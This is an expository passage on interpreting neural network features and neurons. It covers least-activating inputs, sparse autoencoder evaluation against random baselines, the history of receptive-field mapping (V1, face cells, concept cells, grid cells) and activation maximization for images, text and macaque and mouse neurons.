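Hesse and colleagues built a small network modeled on motion-detecting neurons in the fruit fly. One output fires for left-to-right motion unless there is also right-to-left motion. Its top-activating patch shows left-to-right motion, so "left-to-right motion" would be the natural label, but that label would also fit a detector that ignored right-to-left motion. The difference is visible in the patch that activates the output *least*, which shows right-to-left motion.

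They then tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation afterwards.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
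|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches show how much of the drop comes from pasting in any patch. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the least activating patches lowered the activation far more than random patches did. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, where random patches accounted for 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. In the examples Hesse and colleagues examined, the suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For instance, one channel that helps identify Border collies responds negatively to parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

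The word "not" in a label doesn't establish that the excluded concept suppresses the neuron. An earlier method labels neurons with logical expressions, some of which exclude a concept because the neuron's activations don't overlap with it in the dataset. When Hesse and colleagues inserted patches of the excluded concepts, activations fell no further than with random patches, so the concepts did not suppress the neurons, although they also failed to activate them.

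Attempts to correct a model's bias can fail if they overlook what the model infers from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign example had a colored patch. They used a training method that discourages the classifier from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. When they moved the patches to the malignant examples, the classifier got only 17% of those right, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Discouraging it from using either the presence or the absence of a patch as evidence raised this to 43%. On images without patches, overall accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, matching a classifier trained without the bias.

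Hesse and colleagues' main remedy is to examine the least activating inputs as well as the most activating ones. For an autoencoder feature, this means looking at the value before the ReLU, because after the ReLU a feature that the input suppresses looks the same as one it doesn't affect. Their experiments covered only image classifiers, and they leave language models to future work.

### Good scores from networks that learned nothing

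An accurate label can also mislead if readers take its high score as evidence that the network learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained autoencoders on the resulting activity, and labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

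In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were further apart in the smallest model, where the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network turns the same word into a similar pattern of activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on that word alone. The label "the word 'nature'" would be correct and easy to score, but it would describe a regularity in the text, not something the network had learned.

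Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depended on particular tokens. If qₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top excerpts, its entropy is:

H = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that features there are more abstract. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

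The result caused some alarm. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...* (SAE stands for sparse autoencoder), one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to label, and that the sample features from a random network in the paper's appendix were all of this kind. The commenter also quoted a similar test from 2023, in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the autoencoder's features fired on single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations for them.

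These replies are persuasive about what autoencoders find in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing there. But the replies don't show that the average score is evidence of learning. If simple features alone can produce a high average, someone has to examine the features to find out whether there is anything else.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each decoder vector had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Its labels had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal autoencoder. This result is less damaging than it looks, because a vector can meet that condition and still have a component of 0.6 in some learned direction, and the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, was also free to learn.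 When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder vectors at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore depends on the encoder learning when features should fire, but it is a poor test of whether the decoder directions are meaningful.

They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against autoencoders, and the usual response to such criticism is to propose better autoencoders. In another experiment, they tested four leading designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. Real networks may be different, but an autoencoder could easily miss a rare concept such as deception, and another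 feature might then be labelled "deception" instead.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared just 30% of their features. A label may therefore correctly describe a feature that another training run would not produce.

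Progress on better designs is hard to measure, too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited the measures in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark and found that two were too unreliable to use at their standard settings and the others were noisier than expected.

Tasks with known answers offer a more direct check on individual labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found the feature that best predicted the answer in each of many datasets and had GPT-4o label it. GPT-4o labelled the feature that best distinguished male from female historical figures "references to female individuals", which makes sense. Other labels were wrong, and some of the best-predicting features seemed unrelated to the dataset's subject.

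### How many labels hold up when experts check them

Kim and colleagues tried to measure failures across a whole autoencoder. Three researchers with experience in interpretability used the team's system, DECODE, to judge 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They looked at each feature's excerpts, labels and scores and sorted the features into five categories: well explained, missing a surface pattern such as a shared prefix, missing a shared context, noisy (no coherent pattern in the excerpts), or arbitrarily split from another feature.

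In the final results, 45% to 51% of features counted as well explained, depending on the expert. Most of the rest were noisy. Arbitrary splits accounted for only 18 to 57 features, but the system looked for them only between features with similar decoder vectors.

Each expert spent about two hours and gave a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features. A classifier trained on these decisions labelled the rest. Its inputs were summary statistics, such as scores and the amount of agreement between explainers, and did not include the excerpts.

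To check the results, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors relabelled them, and the author made the final decision. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with this set using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results over the five categories, so a perfect match scores 1. The experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

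Part of the reason is that the system was designed to send difficult features to the experts, so the features in the reference set are harder than the autoencoder's features overall. Among the features that each expert judged by hand, 18% to 24% were noisy. After the classifier had labelled the rest, the figure was 43% to 46%. The hand-judged features weren't a random sample, so neither range is a good estimate of the true share of noisy features.

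Kim and colleagues also applied a rule that used only the automatic scores and the system's default thresholds. It classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and correctly identified 10% as noisy. The individual experts identified 67% to 87%, counting the classifier's labels. The rule was lenient, because a feature could pass with an average score above 0.35, although guessing would give 0.5 on each score. A stricter threshold would presumably pass fewer noisy features but reject more good labels.

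Human judgment also had weaknesses. The experts disagreed about how strict to be, and combining all three sets of results raised macro-F1 to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each expert's full results. One expert read the generated labels before the excerpts and later changed three verdicts to "well explained", which Kim and colleagues attribute to the labels' influence. The two who read the excerpts first showed no such bias. One of them wanted to type in new text to see whether the feature fired, but the system did not allow it.

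## The record of receptive-field mapping in neuroscience

Since the 1930s, neuroscientists have described single neurons by what makes them fire, and they could nearly always try another stimulus. Some of their labels have lasted for decades. Others failed because the range of stimuli was too narrow, because the model of the cell was wrong, or because researchers inferred a neuron's function too quickly from what drives it. Researchers can test an artificial network on billions of inputs, which removes some of these problems but not others.

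### How to map a receptive field

The basic way to map a receptive field is to present stimuli, record the neuron's electrical pulses (spikes), and note which stimuli change its firing. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traces this procedure to Haldan Hartline, who recorded from single fibers of a frog's optic nerve while shining light on the retina. Each fiber responded only to light in a particular region. Some fired when the light came on, some when it went off, and some at both times.

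From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the method to the brain. They projected shapes onto a screen in front of anesthetized cats and recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). Hubel later recalled that their first success was an accident. They had been projecting spots from glass slides, and a cell fired when the edge of a slide cast a faint line across the cat's retina.

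Many V1 cells respond most strongly to a line or edge at a certain angle. For "simple" cells, Hubel and Wiesel could map the regions where a bar of light raised the firing rate and the adjacent regions where it lowered the rate. "Complex" cells were also selective for angle but had no such separate regions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell's selectivity comes from inputs whose round receptive fields lie in a row. Researchers can now test this idea with wiring diagrams.

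Orientation-selective cells in V1 are the great success of receptive-field mapping. The label "responds to edges at 45°" predicts how a cell will respond to new bars, and other laboratories found the same kind of cell in other mammals. But the label only describes the cell's response to inputs. In 1988 Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network on a task other than detecting bars and found units that responded to bars much as V1 cells do, so a response to bars doesn't establish that a cell's function is to detect them.

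Mapping by hand is imprecise, and researchers later replaced much of it with averaging. They show many random patterns and average them, giving each pattern a weight equal to the number of spikes it produced. If rᵢ is the response to pattern sᵢ:

estimated filter = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ

This works under certain conditions. Suppose the cell computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w·s, and passes it through some function f. If the pixel values are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then:

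avg[r·s] = avg[f′(w·s)] · w

The average therefore points along the cell's true weights w, whatever the shape of f, unless avg[f′] is zero. It is zero for a cell that squares the sum (a simplified complex cell). Such a cell responds equally to a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place, so the two cancel in the average and leave a blank map, even though the cell is highly selective.

Averaging also misleads when properties of the stimuli are correlated. If two properties have a correlation of 0.8 and the cell responds only to the first, its weights are (1, 0) but the average is proportional to (1, 0.8). The second property gets 80% as much credit as the first, even though it has no effect on the cell. Labelling a feature "deception" when it responds only to "secretly" is the same kind of mistake. Researchers can correct for correlations between properties they have measured, but not for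 correlations with a property they didn't think of.

More data does not correct either error. Even a billion patterns would leave the map blank and only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

Mislocating a cell's receptive field can also corrupt later experiments. Fu quotes a 1964 warning from Horace Barlow and colleagues that a cell with no preferred direction of motion can appear to have one if the moving stimulus is off center.

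### The limits of bars and gratings

By 2000, neuroscientists had a standard account of V1, in which each cell applies a filter like those above and a few simple corrections. Most of the evidence came from bars, spots and gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). In a 2004 talk about "the other 85% of V1", the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen listed five problems with that account. The first two were biased sampling, because electrodes pick up some neurons more easily than others, and biased stimuli, because simple stimuli may never engage much of what a neuron does.

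Olshausen and David Field published the argument behind the 85% figure in 2005. They estimated that experiments had properly characterized about 40% of the neurons in V1, and that standard models explained 30% to 40% of the variance in those neurons' responses under natural conditions. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained. The calculation is rough, and it counts neurons that nobody had recorded as entirely unexplained. But even in the well-characterized neurons, the models left most of the variance unexplained. Models that fit responses to gratings did much worse on natural scenes, so both the stimuli and the models were inadequate.

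The Allen Institute then surveyed the mouse visual cortex on a scale that reduced the sampling problem. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* notes that much of the older work had used stimuli tuned by hand to each neuron, usually in one brain area at a time. The institute instead showed a fixed set of artificial and natural stimuli to 243 mice and recorded nearly 60,000 neurons in six areas. When the neurons were grouped by which stimuli they responded to reliably, the largest group was the neurons that did not respond reliably to any of them.

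Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* states the main result in its title. According to De Vries (2020), in *A Large-scale Standardized Physiological Pipeline Reveals Functional Organization*, researchers had assumed that a cell's responses to gratings captured its key features with only minor deviations, but those responses turned out to have little predictive power.

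Some of this may be specific to the experiment. Michael Buice of the Allen Institute told Technology Networks that mouse vision could be very different from ours. The survey also measured spikes indirectly, through a fluorescent signal that can miss isolated spikes, so some of the apparently unresponsive neurons may have responded.

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, and with its random elements switched off, the network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Sampling bias then comes only from researchers' choices, such as displaying the features with the neatest labels. Olshausen and Field's multiplication still applies, though, so anyone who claims to have labelled a network should report both how much of its activity the features capture and how well the labels predict the features' activations.

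### A mapping method tested where the answer is known

Nobody can check the mapped receptive field of a neuron in the brain against the true one. Fu tested receptive-field mapping in three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18), where a researcher can trace a unit's activation back through the network to the pixels.

He showed the units 33,984 black or white bars that varied in length, width, angle and position. For each unit, he kept the bars that produced at least half of its maximum response to any bar and summed them, weighting each bar by the response it produced. He compared the result with a reference map, which he made by tracing the unit's activation back to the pixels in the 100 patches of natural images that activated it most.

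In AlexNet's second layer, the two methods mostly agreed about where the receptive field was, with a correlation of 0.81 between the horizontal positions they gave. Agreement fell in the deeper layers of AlexNet and VGG16, and rose and fell irregularly in ResNet18.

The main reason seems to be that bars hardly activated the deeper units. No unit in AlexNet responded more strongly to its best bar than to its best natural patch, and the best bar usually produced less than half the average response to the top ten patches. One unit in the third layer responds to a magenta spot near the center of its field. Black and white bars still produced a map for this unit, but it put the field on the wrong side. Colored bars corrected the map, but a set of colored bars four times as large did not change the general decline.

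Fu's reference maps are also imperfect. He checked them by covering parts of images with noise and measuring the change in activation, and the two methods agreed almost perfectly. But both started from the same strongly activating images, so the check couldn't reveal anything missing from those images.

The fault here lay in the stimulus set, and it applies directly to labelling neural network features because these networks are artificial. A wider variety of inputs helps, because a method can return a definite answer even for inputs that barely activate the unit.

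### What face cells respond to

Parts of the macaque's inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, contain clusters of cells that fire more for faces than for other objects. These are called "face cells", probably the best-known label in visual neuroscience after Hubel and Wiesel's. The evidence for the label usually came from comparing the cells' responses to a set of faces with their responses to a set of other things.

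In one of these clusters, Issa (2012) found that a single eye inside the outline of a face was enough to drive nearly all the face-selective cells, even when the eye was in the wrong place. An eye and an outline alone worked nearly as well as a whole face. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, note that face cells also respond partly to clocks and fruit. The researchers generated images that strongly activated the cells, but people saw these images as clearly different from real faces.

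Face cells can also fire without anything that looks like a face. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two macaques looking at complex natural pictures. Cells responded to the part of a picture where a body indicated a face should be, even if something else was there. Earlier experiments had shown faces and bodies separately, on blank backgrounds. Because these stimuli lacked context, researchers wrongly concluded that bodies don't affect whether face cells fire.

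In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues measured how cells in and around the face clusters responded to hundreds of objects. The cells gave graded responses to objects other than faces, and a cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from networks trained to recognize objects in general accounted for this relationship, while color and simple shape did not.

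On this view, a face cell is a direction in a general space of objects:

response = c · f

Here f is a list of numbers describing the image and c is the cell's preferred direction. Faces lie far along that direction, and a clock lies part of the way. A list of the most activating images would contain only faces, although the cell responds to something that all objects have to some degree. Vinken and colleagues criticize studying only the most effective stimulus because it leads researchers to generalize from the cell's strongest responses to its whole range.

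In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed three macaques typically 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. They described every image by 60 numbers from AlexNet. For each cell, they estimated c once from the objects alone and once from the faces alone. If the cell had one preferred direction, the two estimates should match.

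In the 151 cells of the main analysis, the object and face estimates did not agree. The object estimates consistently pointed toward the part of the space where faces lie, while the face estimates pointed in many directions. Neither could predict the responses used to compute the other.

Repeating the analysis in 20-millisecond windows showed why. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two directions matched. Then the face direction changed, and in 62% of cells it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. Nothing similar happened for other objects. Strong firing alone did not cause the switch, because animal bodies without heads made the cells fire more strongly than some faces did, yet the switch did not occur.

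Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells first detect a face, using a code that applies to all objects, and then switch to a code for telling faces apart. This suggests that Vinken and colleagues' result is right about the early response but incomplete about the later one. It also partly supports the old label, since these cells do process faces differently from other objects. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that strict definitions of tuning, with a fixed response to each stimulus, should be dropped (*Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*).

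The fault was in modelling the cell with a single fixed direction. As a control, Shi and colleagues ran their analysis on AlexNet units that have one direction by construction, and the two estimates agreed. A standard language model computes a feature's activation once at each token, so it has no equivalent of the switch at 100 milliseconds. But a feature's relation to some property of the text could still differ inside and outside the labelled category, which is easy to test by fitting the two separately. For example, a "deception" feature might separate deceptive passages from the rest but, among deceptive passages, track something else, such as formality.

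Researchers can also err by interpreting a preference as a purpose. In *When Neurons Discover on Their Own*, Zhang and Ponce moved natural pictures across the receptive fields of groups of neurons and made heat maps of the parts that produced the most firing. Faces, hands and other animal parts stood out to some extent even in V1, and more so at later stages of vision. They suggest that evolution may have tuned the visual system to social signals. That could be true, but a V1 cell that prefers edges would also favor animal parts if these happened to contain more of the right edges. Calling it an animal cell would be a mistake, and testing it with more pictures of the same sort would not reveal the error.

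### Concept cells and the pictures nobody showed

Patients with epilepsy sometimes have electrodes implanted in the brain before surgery, and researchers can use these to record single neurons. Some cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, fire for many different pictures of one person and for the person's written name. Newspapers called one of them the "Jennifer Aniston cell".

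*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that cells in this region respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures in a session. In one of its examples, a cell in the hippocampus was tested with 12 pictures, and 45% of its spikes came in response to the one of Stonehenge. "Stonehenge" is a natural label for the cell, but the other 11 pictures are very little evidence of how it responds to everything else a person can recognize.

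In 2006, Waydo and colleagues estimated how much such experiments miss. They calculated that a cell in this region responds to roughly 0.54% of things, based on the share of cells that responded to one picture, to two, and so on. If an adult can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

Simple arithmetic shows why the cells look so much more specific than that. If every cell responds independently to 0.5% of all objects, and a session has 100 pictures of different objects, about 39% of cells will respond to at least one picture. Of those, 77% will respond to exactly one. Most of the cells that respond will therefore seem to stand for a single object, although each responds to at least 50.

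The estimate of 0.54% may be too high, because researchers tend to show patients familiar people and places, and electrodes can miss cells that rarely fire. Even if the true figure were much lower, a cell could still respond to many other concepts. *The Value of Failure in Science* reports that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the work on the Aniston cell, does not think these are "grandmother cells" as originally imagined, with one cell for one concept.

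It is also unclear what a cell's several pictures have in common. Cao (2025) analyzed 3,581 human neurons and found that some respond to groups of faces with similar visual features, rather than to people the viewer associates with each other. A label that names one person would miss this. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, showed 25 patients 100 images from 10 categories and recorded 4,917 units. A classifier trained on the whole population's activity could identify the category of images outside its training set. So the cells together carry broader information than their individual labels describe.

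This failure comes mostly from testing too few stimuli, which is the problem that artificial networks reduce most. A researcher can record a feature's activation on 10 million tokens instead of 12 pictures, and the results will include any other triggers that occur in the text. But the usual labelling procedure shows the explainer only 20 excerpts, so much of that advantage is lost.

### Grid cells and the size of the box

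The discovery of grid cells shows that researchers can miss a pattern if every test is too small. In 2004 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser reported that cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, fired at several spots as the animal moved around a box about a meter wide. In 2005 the same group let rats run in a circular enclosure two meters across, and the firing spots clearly formed a regular triangular grid that covered the whole floor.

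In a lattice of this kind, with neighboring spots a distance d apart, each spot takes up an area of (√3/2)d². If d is 50 centimeters, that is about 0.22 square meters. A one-meter box then contains only four or five spots, some cut off by the walls, and so few spots could be part of almost any pattern. The larger enclosure contains about fourteen.

The recordings in the smaller box were accurate, but each test covered too small an area, and more hours of recording there would only have given a sharper picture of the same few spots. The same problem arises when researchers label language-model features from short excerpts, such as EleutherAI's 32-token ones. More excerpts of that length would not help.

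### What lowers a neuron's firing, and labels in words

Most of this history concerns what makes neurons fire more. But many neurons in V1 and in V4, a later visual area, fire steadily when the animal looks at a gray screen, so their rate can fall as well as rise. Recent recordings from macaques show that the images that most lower a neuron's rate resemble one another about as much as the images that most raise it.

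Researchers trained networks called "digital twins" to predict each neuron's response to any image, then used the predictions on 1.2 million photographs to pick the most and least activating ones for each neuron. For V4 neurons with graded responses to many images, an image's similarity to these two extremes explained on average 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced the extremes. The least activating images therefore add information, although the two extremes leave most of the variation unexplained.

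Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, turned these extremes into labels with a procedure very similar to the one used for language models. For each of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, they took the 15 most activating photographs, and for neurons with graded responses they also took the 15 least activating. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro described every photograph in detail, then used the descriptions to write a label for each extreme. They told it to use visual terms such as "a glossy, dark spherical form" instead of "an eye", which guards against the mistake that gave face cells an overstated label.

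To test a label, they had an image generator draw new pictures from it. They rotated, scaled and shifted each picture to find the version with the strongest effect, using the digital twin to predict the neuron's response. As a control, they put random photographs through the same search. The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture with a predicted response in the top or bottom 5% of responses to natural images.

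| Area and label | Neurons | Pictures drawn from the label | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, raises firing | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, lowers firing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, raises firing | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, lowers firing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The V1 labels mention the angles of edges and the spacing of stripes, as one would expect from Hubel and Wiesel's work, although nobody gave the model this information. Labels for what lowers firing in V1 did much worse. Lad and colleagues suggest that one description may be too narrow to cover the many ways an image can lower a cell's firing, or that words and image generators may be too imprecise to specify exact angles and spacings.

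These are good results for the field, but the test is more lenient than the percentages suggest. It counts only the best picture for each neuron, so a label could pass even if most pictures that fit it had little effect. It also doesn't check what else activates the neuron. The label "eye-like form" would pass for a cell that responds equally well to buttons, and "Stonehenge" would pass for a cell with 50 other triggers. Testing pictures that don't fit the label would address this, and with a digital twin it would take very little work.

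The study also selected favorable neurons, keeping only the 84% of recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4 whose responses the twin predicted well. Every stage depends on similar photographs. The 1.2 million images came from ImageNet, the network inside the V4 twin was trained on ImageNet, and Gemini and the image generator were probably trained on similar material. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the labels might not hold for other kinds of images, such as drawings or scientific pictures. They have not yet shown the generated pictures to a monkey.

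## Synthetic inputs that maximize a unit, and adversarial inputs

A researcher can build an input that strongly activates a unit, adjusting it step by step until the activation stops rising, instead of searching a collection for one. This method is called activation maximization, and the resulting image is called a feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah and colleagues, gives the main argument for this method, that optimization can separate what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, but an optimizer can draw the eyes alone.

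### Building the input

The optimizer starts from an image x of random noise and looks for a high value of:

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a regularizer (a penalty on images that look unnatural), and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The network's weights stay fixed. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, which states for every pixel how much the total would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

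new x = x + ε · gradient of [a(x) − λR(x)]

The number ε sets the size of the step. If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x, the image of a given contrast that activates it most is a scaled copy of the weights w. A researcher can then tell from that one image how the unit responds to every other image. This is not guaranteed for units deep in a network, because their activation is not a weighted sum of the pixels.

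Without a regularizer, the search usually ends in an image that looks like noise, partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose a simple unit computes a weighted sum of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colors), where each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard for a person to notice. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the signs are random, it typically moves by only about 0.04. The gradient gives the optimizer all the right signs, which a photograph would almost never contain by chance.

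Olah and colleagues say a second cause of the noise is that many image networks skip or pool neighboring pixels between layers, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They say they don't fully understand why the noise forms.

Regularizers suppress this noise in different ways. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels removes fine noise, but it also discourages sharp edges, which the unit may respond to. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favors patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. Searching only among images that a separate generator network can produce gives the most realistic pictures, but then it's hard to tell what came from the unit and what from the generator. Restricting the search to real photographs gives top-activating inputs again.

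A forum post, *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, objects that the noise may contain patterns the network uses. It cites work by Ilyas and colleagues showing that image classifiers rely on patterns too fine for people to notice. If so, a regularizer may make the picture clear by removing part of what drives the unit. The post's author became less worried on learning that one well-known series of visualizations relied mainly on shifting, scaling and rotating the image. However, the unit may also respond to patterns that these constraints removed.

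A single optimized picture can also suggest too narrow a label. One of Olah and colleagues' pictures suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several pictures together, both to activate the neuron and to differ from each other. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. For another neuron, the same method produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars.

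### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent changes an input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Words are discrete, so "dog" cannot move slightly toward "wolf" and still be a word. Gradient ascent on text must therefore either push its result toward real words or produce inputs that are not words.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used an optimizer to find inputs that maximize the activation of each of 924 BERT neurons. BERT normally receives each word as a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each item in its vocabulary, with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. The optimizer could set these numbers freely, which allowed arbitrary mixtures of words, and it ran for 5,000 steps per neuron without a regularizer. For comparison, they also fed in every vocabulary item and kept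 the one that activated the neuron most.

The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real words. They also didn't resemble words. The average cosine similarity between an optimized input and the nearest word was 0.124, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimized input was not the word that activated the neuron most. The optimized inputs came close to words only when they were optimized for 250 to 450 neurons at once.

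Baeumel and colleagues conclude that real words reach only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation, so an interpretation based on words is unlikely to capture what the neuron encodes. The measurement is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. BERT receives only real words in normal use, so activations near 42 may never occur, and a label that correctly describes the neuron's behavior up to 1.28 could be enough. Because the optimization had no regularizer, its result may also be the textual equivalent of the noise in images optimized without constraints. Each input had only one optimized word, so the experiment provides little evidence about neurons that respond to phrases or context.

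### Optimized images for neurons in the brain

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain, so neuroscientists use two other methods to find stimuli that maximize a neuron's response. One is trial and error guided by the neuron's responses, and the other is optimization on an artificial network that predicts those responses.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used trial and error to find images that made neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques fire strongly. A generator network turned lists of 4,096 numbers into images. The researchers showed a monkey 40 images for a tenth of a second each, kept the ten that produced the most firing, and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly altering the lists. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

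The images became significantly more effective in 45 of 46 experiments. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to evolved and natural images differed significantly, and the evolved image produced the higher response in 24 of these. When the team ran the procedure on units of an artificial network, most evolved images activated their unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. This suggests that a larger set of photographs might not have contained anything better in the original experiments either.

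Among 2,550 natural pictures, one neuron responded best to monkeys' faces and torsos. Evolving images for it three times produced a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. "Monkey" fits the photographs, but the evolved images suggest that a certain arrangement of colors and shapes is enough to excite the neuron. Images evolved for another site repeatedly showed a black dot on a tan background, which fits Issa's finding that a single eye can drive many face cells. Other evolved images didn't look like anything with a name. That may be common. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

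The second approach is faster because most of the search runs on a computer. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* (2019) describes an experiment by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who used an artificial network to design images for neurons in the macaque's area V4. The neurons were on average about 40% more active for these images than for natural ones. But the network predicted responses to the synthetic images with only about 54% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% for natural images. Optimization tends to produce images unlike those the model was trained on, so it is important to test them on the animal.

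Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, did this for mouse V1. They recorded responses to 5,000 photographs on the first day, trained a network to predict those responses, and optimized an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse overnight. Over the following days, they showed the mice these images while recording from the same neurons. Under the standard account of V1, the best stimulus is a Gabor patch, a small set of stripes that fades out at the edges. Many of the optimized images instead had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. The table compares the optimized images with other stimuli for the same neurons.

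| Compared with | Neurons | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive field from a linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches is the most informative, because many years of mapping with stripes could not have shown that another kind of image works better. The size of the effect may not be typical, though, because the team considered only neurons that both models predicted fairly well, and chose those for which the deep network had the largest advantage over the linear model.

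Walker and colleagues got nearly the same image each time they ran the optimizer from a different starting image, and inferred that these neurons had few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the image that leave the response high. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) searched for such changes directly in a later study from the same laboratory, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. For each neuron, they optimized 20 images to be as different from each other as possible while keeping the predicted response to each at or above 85% of the maximum.

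For many neurons, the pattern in one part of the receptive field stayed fixed across the 20 images, while a fine texture in the other part could shift position without much effect on the response. When the team showed the images to the mice, the average response was 75% of the response to the single best image, not far below the predicted 85%. Images that filled the whole receptive field with shifting texture produced only 31% of the response to the varied images, while images that combined a fixed part with a shifting part produced 86%.

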